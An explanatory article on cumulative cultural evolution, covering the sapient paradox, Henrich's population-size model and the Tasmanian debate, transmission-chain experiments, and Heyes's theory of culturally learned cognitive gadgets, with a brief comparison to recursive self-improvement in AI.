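# Cumulative culture as an earlier upgrade of human cognitive capacity

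## What does it mean to say that culture upgraded human minds?

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skills that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until they exceed what one person could invent alone. Arithmetic, writing and science all developed this way. An ordinary schoolchild can now do things with numbers and text that no adult could do 50,000 years ago, although much the same genes build both brains. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how socially learned behaviour changes over time, attribute most of the difference to what people learn and the tools they think with. Whether this means that culture upgraded the human mind depends a good deal on what "mind" covers and what counts as an upgrade.

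### An old brain and recent skills

Renfrew (2013), in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, uses the term "sapient paradox" for the puzzle of why symbolic culture and settled life took so long to develop if the necessary genes were in place so early. On Renfrew's dating, *Homo sapiens* emerged in Africa around 200,000 years ago. There are few signs of symbolic thought before farming: shell beads and a piece of ochre with an incised grid from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 70,000 years old, and later the painted caves of France and Spain. Villages, towns and cities came only with agriculture, after about 11,000 years ago.

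Part of the answer may be that the brain had not yet reached its modern form. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz, in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), reconstructed the inside of the braincase for 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Brain size already fell within today's range 300,000 years ago; the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) gives around 1,400 millilitres for the oldest skulls. But the early brains were long and low. Only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the round shape of present-day brains, and the regions that bulged include some that people use for working memory, tool use and numbers. Shape is weak evidence about wiring, so nobody knows how much this mattered for thinking. The late change in shape shrinks the paradox but doesn't remove it, because some 30,000 years still separate the youngest plausible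 date for the modern shape from the first writing.

The dates for the skills themselves are less certain the further back they go. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue that because every living human population has full language, the capacity for it probably predates the first split between those populations. They pooled 15 genetic studies and put that split at about 135,000 years ago, though the individual estimates range from 53,000 to 210,000. This gives a latest date for the capacity but doesn't show when people first spoke. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, think that recognisably modern language is about half a million years old and that Neanderthals had something like it too.

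Counting leaves traces only when people mark something durable. d'Errico, Doyon and colleagues (2017), in *From number sense to number symbols*, examined a notched baboon bone from Border Cave in South Africa, 44,000 to 42,000 years old, and found that people had added notches at different times, as they would to keep a running tally. They also argue that marks on a hyena bone from a Neanderthal site in France, 72,000 to 60,000 years old, may record numbers. However, Courtenay, d'Errico and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying potential palaeolithic artificial memory systems via Spatial statistics*, concede that a record can be hard to tell from an ornament if the carver used the same tool throughout.

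Tallying by about 40,000 years ago remains plausible, but the bolder claim that people at that date shared a code of signs does not have good support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) compared engraved objects from caves in south-western Germany with protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, and found the oldest tablets statistically indistinguishable from the engravings. The paper did not call the engravings writing, because the same sign repeats far too often. *Coding choices and short-sequence artifacts* (Koplenig, 2026) then showed that random dice throws, cut to the same lengths, reproduce the resemblance.

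| Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|
| By 135,000 years ago, perhaps far earlier | Capacity for language |
| 44,000–42,000 years ago | Probable tallies on bone |
| 3400 BCE | Writing in Mesopotamia |
| 2000 BCE | Positional numerals in Mesopotamia |
| 1450 CE | Printing with movable type in Europe, centuries after printing began in East Asia |
| 1600s | Organised experimental science |
| 1940s | Electronic programmable computers |

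In positional numerals, a digit's place determines its value, so the 3 in 347 means three hundred. The table uses the date that historians of mathematics usually give, but d'Errico and colleagues put Mesopotamian place value about six centuries later. The gaps between dates in the table narrow towards the present. This probably reflects a real acceleration, although early inventions are easier to miss because wooden tallies rot and people who compile such lists remember recent inventions best.

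### What makes culture cumulative

Many animals learn from each other without building on what they learn. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reviewed the definitions in use and identified four core criteria for cumulative culture. First, an individual or group changes a behaviour or its product. Second, others acquire the change by social learning, which covers observation, imitation, teaching and language. Third, the change improves performance by some measure. Fourth, these steps repeat, so that one improvement builds on another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this does not meet the criteria because no meerkat improves on the habit. Fashions in first names do not meet them either, since they change without improving.

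Homing pigeons meet the criteria for cumulative culture. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one bird learned a route home and then flew it with a partner that didn't know the route. Over five "generations", the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird in the pair with a new, naive one. The final routes were shorter than those of lone birds or fixed pairs that had flown just as often.

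So the core criteria can't be the whole story of human success, or pigeons would have cities. Mesoudi and Thornton add five extended criteria, which as of 2018 they had found in no species but ours:

- **Functional dependence:** later steps need earlier ones, as calculus needs arithmetic.
- **Diversification:** one lineage branches into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower.
- **Recombination:** people join ideas from separate lineages, as a growing share of patents has done since 1870.
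- **Exaptation:** an old device takes on a new job. Shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges first made for castle and cathedral doors.
- **Niche construction:** culture creates new things to be good at. Nobody needed a better car tyre before there were cars.

A pigeon's route has a best version, and the birds can't improve on it once they find it, but culture that meets the extended criteria keeps opening new problems. It also becomes harder to learn, because each generation has more steps to master before it can add anything new. Mesoudi and Thornton treat the familiar test, that no individual could have invented the result alone, as a consequence of these extended criteria. They admit that nobody can run this test properly, because volunteers have already learned so much from other people before they arrive at the laboratory.

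Some evolutionary psychologists give culture less credit and attribute complex human behaviour to genetically evolved intelligence, which responds differently in different surroundings. Mesoudi and Thornton quote an observation against this view by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of cultural evolution research. The same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay, but each people depends on techniques that the others lack.

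### Four things "capacity" can mean

Suppose someone has to multiply 347 by 86. Her cognitive hardware, meaning the brain as genes and ordinary development build it before any particular culture trains it, helps very little. It gives her a rough sense of quantity, shared with other animals, that distinguishes 8 from 16 easily but 15 from 16 badly. That sense can't produce the exact answer, 29,842. *An archaeological approach to numbers* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) points out that all humans have this number sense but not all societies have numbers.

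Long multiplication is a learned mental procedure that lets a student multiply 347 by 86. It breaks the problem into products of single digits, which she knows by heart from the times table. Six times 347 is 2,082, eighty times 347 is 27,760, and the two add up to 29,842. Learning this procedure changed her brain, as all learning does, but the change came from her schooling and her genes stayed the same.

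Without her pencil, she has to hold 2,082 in memory while she works out 27,760, and she quite likely loses one of them. Her performance with tools has dropped, but the procedure in her head has not changed. The two can even move in opposite directions. A person who has used a calculator for twenty years gets more sums right than before but may no longer remember how to do one on paper.

A group can also perform better without any of its members becoming more capable. Ten clerks who check each other's sums, for example, can produce a more reliable table than any of them could alone. Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, recount the classic case of Francis Galton, who averaged fairgoers' widely scattered guesses at the weight of an ox and came within 1 percent of the truth. Groups can also pool different skills. In one experiment,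 some sticklebacks knew the way to a food patch and others knew how to get into the feeder. Shoals that combined both kinds with untrained fish did better than shoals with only one kind or none.

A person's realised capacity is what she can do with a given brain, training and set of tools. Culture almost certainly raised it. Whether culture also built new mechanisms of thought, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls "cognitive gadgets", is disputed, and whether it changed the brain's hardware is a question about genes. People who disagree about the "upgrade" are often talking about different changes.

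### Improving the improver

Some cultural changes make a culture better at producing further improvements. Writing does this by preserving and spreading later discoveries, including discoveries about how to write. A better fish trap brings in more fish, but the next improvement to the trap is about as hard to find as the last. The distinction is useful but not sharp, since more fish may feed more inventors. Mesoudi and Thornton suggest a feedback loop of this kind when they note that reading and writing seem to increase intelligence, which may in turn help culture to accumulate.

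How far a loop like this can go depends on its reinvestment factor, k, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement yields. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the letter from nuclear physics during a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of that debate, contains the best small example.

A compiler translates other programs into code a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes them faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself. Normally this makes the compiler faster only once, because the faster version applies the same optimisations as the slow one. But if the compiler never has time to look for every possible speed-up, a faster version finds more of them in the same time.

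Say the original runs at speed 1 and finds improvements worth 20%. The new version runs at 1.2, so it searches 1.2 times as much and finds improvements worth 24% over the original. The version after that reaches 24.8%. The successive gains are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, each a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. Adding them all up gives

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), for k between 0 and 1.

To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying it by k gives the same series without its leading 1, so kS = S − 1, and S = 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.2 the final speed is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The compiler improves itself for ever and never gets more than 25% faster. (Yudkowsky calls the assumption of straight proportion unrealistic; it is there to keep the sum simple.)

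When k is above 1, each round adds more than the last and the total grows without limit. At k = 1.2, the total exceeds 32 after ten rounds. Only something outside the formula, such as a shortage of fuel or ideas, can stop the growth. Yudkowsky's fission figures show how sharp the threshold is. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 others, one neutron produces about 1,700 in all before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the reaction doubles about every 1,160 rounds.

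How long that takes depends on generation time, the length of one full round of the loop. 1,160 rounds take just over a second if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but 29,000 years if each lasts 25 years because every improvement has to wait for a new set of pupils to grow up.

When applied to culture, k is a metaphor, as Yudkowsky says. Nobody has a unit that measures both the alphabet and the experimental method, and k may change from one round to the next. A constant k above 1 gives compound growth, at a steady percentage per round. Runaway growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, requires something more, such as a rising k or ever shorter rounds. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* addresses a related question by modelling whether AI progress would speed up or slow down as it feeds back on itself once AI systems do the research.

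*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That 1% is not k, because calculating k would require knowing how much further improvement the saved time leads to.

Recursive self-improvement usually means a loop in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements, but people disagree about how widely the term applies. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends it to cases where humans still do almost all of the work. Yudkowsky reserves it for systems that rewrite their own thinking algorithms. He holds that each advance in human knowledge led, on average, to more than one further advance (k above 1), while human brains stayed largely unchanged. On that view, an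 AI that redesigned itself would be the first recursive self-improver. Others answer that people have been improving themselves recursively for thousands of years through culture.

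## How does a population come to know more than any member could work out?

People learn most of what they know about surviving in a particular place from others. Joseph Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) illustrates this with an American expedition of 1854. Lieutenant Isaac Strain and his men, 27 in all, set out across Panama to look for a canal route and ignored the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. Though they were experienced frontiersmen, they couldn't replace a broken fishhook, failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely, and poisoned themselves with local plants and a toad. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest. Probably no Cuna could have worked out their whole way of life alone either.

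### How an improvement spreads and stays

In a village where people fish with nets, one net-maker might tie a tighter knot, as an experiment or by mistake, and catch more fish. The process needs variation of this kind, but she doesn't need to know why the knot is better. Her neighbours then have to copy her rather than somebody else. Learners often can't judge a skill directly, so they go by signs of it, such as the size of the catch or the number of people already watching. Henrich calls the status that comes with this attention "prestige", and argues that sought-after experts can receive deference in return for access to them.

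The copies also have to be accurate. If apprentices' copying errors outweigh the new knot's advantage, the village is no better off. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues describe one way to reduce such losses. A young hunter picks the three best hunters and does whatever most of them do, which filters out mistakes that only one of them makes. If enough of the improvement survives, the next generation starts from the tighter knot and may improve it further. The psychologist Michael Tomasello popularised the name "ratchet effect" for this, after the toothed device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. The metaphor slightly overstates the effect, because a population can also lose what it has learned.

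People also combine improvements that arose separately. Mesoudi and Thornton report that models with recombination often produce exponential growth in the number of cultural traits. Recombination also helps to explain why two people so often invent the same thing at about the same time, as happened with calculus and the telephone, since the parts were already available to both.

Henrich calls a population that works in this way a "collective brain". He claims that larger and better connected populations improve their culture faster and can keep more complicated skills going, even if their members are no cleverer than anyone else. The term doesn't mean that the group has a mind of its own.

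### A model with a break-even population

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) had already turned this claim into a formula. The model has N learners, each with some level of skill at a task. In every generation, all of them try to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short. The most common result is α below the expert's level, and β measures how widely the results scatter. A few learners end up better than the expert through a lucky guess or mistake. Skills that are hard to copy have a large α, and β is large when people draw very different conclusions from watching the same thing.

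Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577β above its commonest value, and the best of N people drawn from it lies, on average, β ln N above the group's average (ln is the natural logarithm). So the expert starts β ln N ahead of the group. The next generation's average then lands α − 0.577β below the expert. The change in average skill is the expert's lead minus this loss:

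Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which means ln N = α/β − 0.577. The break-even number of learners is therefore

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, this gives e^6.423, or about 616 people. If α/β is 5, it gives e^4.423, or about 83. Henrich considers a fall in the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000. The table shows the resulting change per generation for three skills, in units of β.

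| α/β | Break-even number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The hardest skill declines after the population shrinks, while the other two still improve, but more slowly. So a shrinking population should lose its most difficult crafts and keep the rest.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of learners always adds the same amount, 0.69β, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. A larger β, meaning more scatter among the learners, also helps, because a population in which everybody makes the same mistake never finds anything better.

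The model covers a single skill, with no recombination and no steps that depend on earlier ones, so it doesn't capture how learning takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. With α and β fixed, skill would rise or fall forever. Henrich makes it level off by assuming that as people lose skill, they end up with techniques that are easier to copy.

### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, by Henrich's account. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and nets. Some of the difference seems to come from losses on the island. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago,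 and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record by about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappeared at roughly the same time, though stone tools became slightly finer. From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich calculates that about 800 people were available to learn a given craft, and argues that this was too few for the hardest skills.

Henrich uses Tierra del Fuego to argue against the possibility that the Tasmanians gave these things up because they weren't worth the trouble in that climate. Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania and offered similar food, yet people there fished with lines, spears and nets, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process using seven tools. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had kept in touch with larger populations on the mainland to the north.

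Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that Tasmania lost any complex skill. The only loss they accept as certain is the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving it up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and learned a large repertoire of songs and dances, all of which were probably harder than making bone points. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to pull along as they swam.

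Henrich's best answer is that people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so even a simple bone point may have been part of a complex craft. The evidence for the rest of the Tasmanian example is weak. One archaeologist has argued that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, and Henrich concedes that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools. When Henrich and colleagues replied to the critique later in 2016, they left Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the original example remains poorly supported.

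### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the number of learners, which archaeologists can only guess at. A common design is the transmission chain, in which each participant or group stands for a generation and passes something on to the next. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) describes chains in which people watched their predecessors for five minutes and then had five minutes to build a paper plane or a tower of raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Later generations' planes flew further and their towers were taller.

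In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size by having 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, as Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports. Each group saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and lose the complicated one for good, as Henrich's model predicts.

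Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded the opposite, that larger groups had performed worse. This experiment is therefore not enough to establish the original claim on its own, but others support it. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found an advantage for larger groups among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. In another study, participants used unfamiliar software to copy a target image, and the copies became more accurate over the generations when each person could learn from five predecessors. One experiment, however, found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues suggest that its task was too easy. That explanation fits the model, but it is also a convenient one to offer after the fact.

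None of this shows how much population size mattered outside the laboratory. Caldwell's main worry is scale, since a few minutes of practice is a poor substitute for years of apprenticeship. Bell's field study in Tonga, described by Henrich and colleagues, comes closer. Bell tracked women learning a weaving technique that was new to them, found that their skill fit the Gumbel curve, and estimated α and β from the results. The estimates made it quite plausible that the technique would be lost if the teachers weren't skilled enough. It had in fact died out on Tonga after European contact, and people started reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

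### Which people count as the population?

Islands offer a reasonable test, because the sea limits how much people can learn from their neighbours. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island peoples around the time of early European contact in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They scored each tool by its number of working parts. In the science writer Matt Ridley's example, a stick for prying clams off a reef scores one and a baited bamboo crab trap scores 16. Larger populations, up to Hawaii's 275,000, had more varied and more complex tools. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) disputes that the Oceanic data support Henrich's model.

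Results from the mainland are mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that population size predicted the toolkits of 40 farming and herding peoples, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. But the 2016 critique, which Collard co-wrote with Vaesen, covers eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Only two found the predicted link, and four of the other six found that toolkits were correlated with environmental risk alone. Even the positive results may have another explanation, because larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets better through practice however many other people are trying to learn the trade.

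Henrich and colleagues reply that most of these studies counted the wrong people. N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than the local group an anthropologist recorded. One dataset treats nine groups of Shoshone in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and held yearly rituals. The head counts are also unreliable, since one source gives 360 and another 3,900 for the same Californian people. Henrich and colleagues also say that three of the six negative studies used much the same data and that a fourth contained no test.

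The point about contact is right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any negative result among neighbouring peoples to unmeasured contact. A good test would have to measure contact by recording who learned from whom, or at least how many techniques neighbouring groups shared.

The critics also attack the assumption that everybody copies the best person. In Vaesen's simulations, population size stops mattering if children copy only their parents or only the majority. Henrich had addressed part of this objection in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. Improvement and loss both slow down, but the break-even population stays the same unless p is zero, which is unlikely for most crafts. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from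 a parent, but boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters.

Applying the idea to the deep past is much more speculative. In 2009 Powell, Shennan and Thomas used a similar model to explain why signs of complex and symbolic culture appear at different dates in different regions. If they are right, part of the "sapient paradox" arose because people had the necessary brains but too few of them were in contact. Vaesen and colleagues dispute this using later genetic estimates. These suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when such signs appeared there, 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, and that Europe's was at a historic low when they appeared in Europe. However, the estimates keep changing. Population size probably sets some limit on what a culture can maintain, but nobody has shown that it explains when these signs appeared.

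### Better wheels without better understanding

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, looked at whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. The students moved the weights to try to make the wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. Two things determine its speed. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights placed off-centre, towards the top and right, can give it a better start. The fastest design is a compromise between the two.

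The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their scores, to the next person. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next person did. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the time to the bottom from about 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have gone at about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum. Understanding didn't improve. The average score on the ten pairs was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, both better than guessing under the test's scoring.

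In 14 further chains, the students could also write down a theory of the wheel and pass it on, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a correct theory of just one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it, and came to understand that factor better and the other worse. With only two factors, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out. An incomplete theory held with confidence might do real harm when making a bow, which depends on many more factors.

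But the students weren't choosing at random. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided arrangements that were bad on both counts, and that even imperfect understanding counts as understanding. Derex and colleagues agree that such hunches probably sped up the improvement. The wheel was also easy to improve in one respect, because every attempt produced an exact score.

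Dunstone, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, tested whether cumulative improvement depends on deliberate thought. People searched a grid for hidden rewards after seeing someone else's choices, and in some rounds had to keep numbers in mind as well. The researchers used the results to simulate a chain of generations, in which scores rose almost as much with the distraction as without it. Scores levelled off below the maximum in both cases, so simple copying was not enough to reach it.

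Much improvement, then, needs neither smarter individuals nor insight into why a technique works. In Henrich's model α and β never change, so the hundredth generation is as good at learning as the first and does better only because it has better people to copy. Understanding can come afterwards and help with the next step, as when people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines and engineers used this knowledge to build better ones. But it may never come. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When researchers asked why, people said that it was just their custom and that the ash wasn't necessary.

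## Does culture change how people think, or only what they know?

In Henrich's model, apprentices inherit better techniques from each generation of experts but never get better at learning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that real people do get better at learning. She borrows a metaphor from Thomas Aquinas to say that culture supplies the mills of the mind as well as the grist. The grist is what people know and do, such as beliefs, skills and techniques, and the mills are the mental mechanisms that process it.

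Heyes uses reading as her model case. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes for reading to have evolved, yet fluent readers have brain mechanisms that specialise in print. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think, want and feel) arise in much the same way. Children build them using general-purpose learning and the experience that other people provide. She calls such a mechanism a cognitive gadget, as opposed to a cognitive instinct, which owes its design mainly to genetic selection. The two terms mark the ends of a continuum, and she doesn't claim that any ability comes from culture alone.

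Culture accumulates through imitation, language and teaching. If people learned these skills from earlier generations, then culture improved some of the abilities that produce it.

### What babies start with

Heyes argues that human babies start with much the same mental equipment as chimpanzees, apart from some small genetic changes. People are more tolerant of one another than other apes are and get more pleasure from social rewards, so children can learn from many adults, not just their mothers. Newborns also attend to faces and speech. They turn their heads for longer to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar synthetic sounds. Humans probably form associations faster than other apes and can learn more of them at once.

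Heyes originally also listed better executive functions, such as working memory and the ability to hold back a response, as genetic. Two commentators on her book, Braem and Hommel, suggested that these might come from culture and associative learning too. She now finds that plausible. If they are right, the genetic list would be even shorter.

Nothing on the list is specific to imitation or mindreading, and on this point Heyes disagrees with those who propose evolved instincts. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* describes one such proposal, natural pedagogy, which holds that infants have an innate, specialised tendency to prioritise information that comes with eye contact, baby talk and prompt responses. Heyes explains much of the same behaviour by reward. When an adult makes eye contact and then looks away at something, it is usually worth looking at, so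 a baby that simply likes faces can learn to follow the adult's gaze.

### How a baby might learn to imitate

A boy who sees men standing with their hands behind their backs can copy them, but he can't see himself do it, and what he feels is nothing like what he saw. Psychologists call the problem of matching the two the correspondence problem. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore proposed that humans have an inborn device for matching other people's movements to their own. Heyes objects that this doesn't explain how the device finds the match.

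Her own theory, associative sequence learning, needs only the ability to link things that happen together.

1. A baby closes her hand while looking at it. The command to move and the sight of the movement occur together, again and again, until her brain links them.
2. She can't see her own face, so someone or something else has to provide the matching sight. Her father raises his eyebrows when she raises hers. Mirrors help in the same way, and so do games in which everyone makes the same movement at once.
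3. The link works in both directions. When she later sees someone raise their eyebrows, the sight activates her own command for that movement. She can now copy it, though she doesn't have to.
4. Once she has a stock of links, she can copy actions that she has never performed. When she watches a new dance, she learns the order of what she sees, and the links call up the matching movements in the same order.

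Much of the experience in the second step depends on culture. Heyes thinks humans imitate better than other apes mainly because they grow up with more of this experience, and only secondarily because they learn associations better.

The best evidence that people learn to imitate comes from training experiments. Adults don't normally copy a robot's movements, but after briefly moving in time with one, they copied it as much as they copied people. Other kinds of training abolished or reversed the tendency to imitate. People who learned a series of key presses by watching could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions as the model's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs, as one would expect if they had learned links between particular sights and particular movements. These experiments are good evidence about how adults imitate but weaker evidence about where the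 ability came from, because training could also alter an instinct. Heyes accepts that they support her theory only as the best available explanation.

Newborns could provide a more direct test, since they have had almost no time to learn. In 1977 Meltzoff and Moore reported that newborns copied facial expressions and hand movements. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that they had followed more than 100 infants through their first weeks and found no imitation of any gesture they tested. In 2021 Davis and colleagues pooled 336 results and found evidence of imitation on average, but the size of the effect varied with the research group, and none of the 13 differences in method they checked explained why. Brown concludes from this in *Is cultural evolution always fast?* that there is still no clear evidence that newborns imitate, though flaws in the methods might be hiding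 it.

Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers, who argue that imitation is innate, cite a study of macaques in their first week of life. Some of the monkeys smacked their lips more after seeing a person do so than after seeing a coloured disc turn. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) replies that the experimenters measured only one gesture, a friendly one. The monkeys were being raised apart from their mothers and may have been trying anything that might get a response. A convincing test would need at least two gestures, and the monkeys would have to make more of whichever one they had just seen.

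Proof that newborns copy a wide range of gestures would be a much bigger problem for Heyes's theory than proof that they copy one or two expressions. According to Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, she already allows that a few links, such as those for smiling and frowning, may be inborn.

### Do children learn to read minds as they learn to read print?

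The usual test of mindreading is about false beliefs. Children hear a story in which a girl puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the ball to a box. They then have to say where she will look for it when she comes back. Most three-year-olds say the box, and most five-year-olds correctly say the basket.

Heyes thinks that children learn to understand minds from people who already can, largely through conversation. Her most striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first cohort learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states, and a second cohort learned it later, when it had more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first cohort did worse on a false-belief test, although its members were ten years older. If people learned about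 minds by introspection, or by testing their own theories, the extra ten years should have helped. Pyers and Senghas also followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed during that time improved on the test.

The study was small, but its result is hard to explain if mindreading matures by itself. Someone who thinks mindreading is an instinct could still argue that language helps people use an ability they already have. Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, raises a related doubt about the wider evidence. He finds it unsurprising that conversation improves scores on verbal tests. But the Nicaraguan test needed very little language, so his point applies less well there.

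Studies of infants seem to be evidence against this. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who had not seen a toy change places. The infants looked longer when the actor reached for the toy's real location, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Other researchers have reported similar results for apes, who never have conversations about minds. Heyes replies that looking times may reflect simpler processes, such as attention to colours and movements, or a separate system that works without language. Several attempts to replicate the infant results have failed. Morin, who used to support this research, writes that Heyes changed his mind about it, though he doesn't think later data confirmed her explanation of one famous experiment.

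Twin studies can't settle whether an ability is innate, because they measure how much genetic differences explain variation between people. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation in how many legs people have. Heyes infers that genes matter little to mindreading because, at age five, identical twins are no more alike in it than fraternal twins. *Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto* (Del Giudice, 2019) accuses her of citing evidence selectively. She conceded that she had misreported a twin study of imitation, in which genetic differences accounted for about 30% of the variation at age two.

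Morin's main objection is to the comparison with print. Children never learn to read without training, and many fail even with a lot of it, while mindreading may be universal. Mindreading develops at different ages and in different orders in different societies, but social conditions also affect the age of puberty. Girls with absent fathers, for example, tend to reach puberty earlier, but nobody concludes from this that puberty is cultural in the way literacy is.

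Heyes answers that an absent father only changes the timing of puberty, whereas conversation provides the content of mindreading. She also doubts that everyone becomes good at mindreading. When researchers showed typical adults a film of four people spending an evening together and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling, scores ranged from 40% to 93%. This undermines the impression that mindreading is effortless, but it doesn't show why people's scores differ.

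Heyes is more cautious about language, a field in which she calls herself an outsider. She cites evidence that children learn grammar with the same sequence learning they use for other tasks, and that adults correct children's grammar far more often than Noam Chomsky assumed when he argued that grammar is innate. But she thinks experiments may no longer be able to resolve the dispute, partly because the theory of innate grammar has changed so often.

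### Genes for learning from other people

Joseph Henrich and Michael Tomasello take a position between these two. They attribute what humans can do mostly to culture, but think genetic evolution specifically prepared people to learn from one another. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

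| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social problems, such as copying a solution | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Toddlers are not cleverer than chimpanzees at everything. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion that early social skills serve as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human cognition.

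But the same results fit Heyes's theory. The children had already spent two and a half years with adults who talked to them, pointed at things and copied them. A baby who is only a little friendlier and more attentive than a young chimpanzee could learn a great deal in that time. The apes also had to interpret the signals of another species. The study therefore supports the view that humans have some advantage in social learning by the age of two and a half, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage is present at birth.

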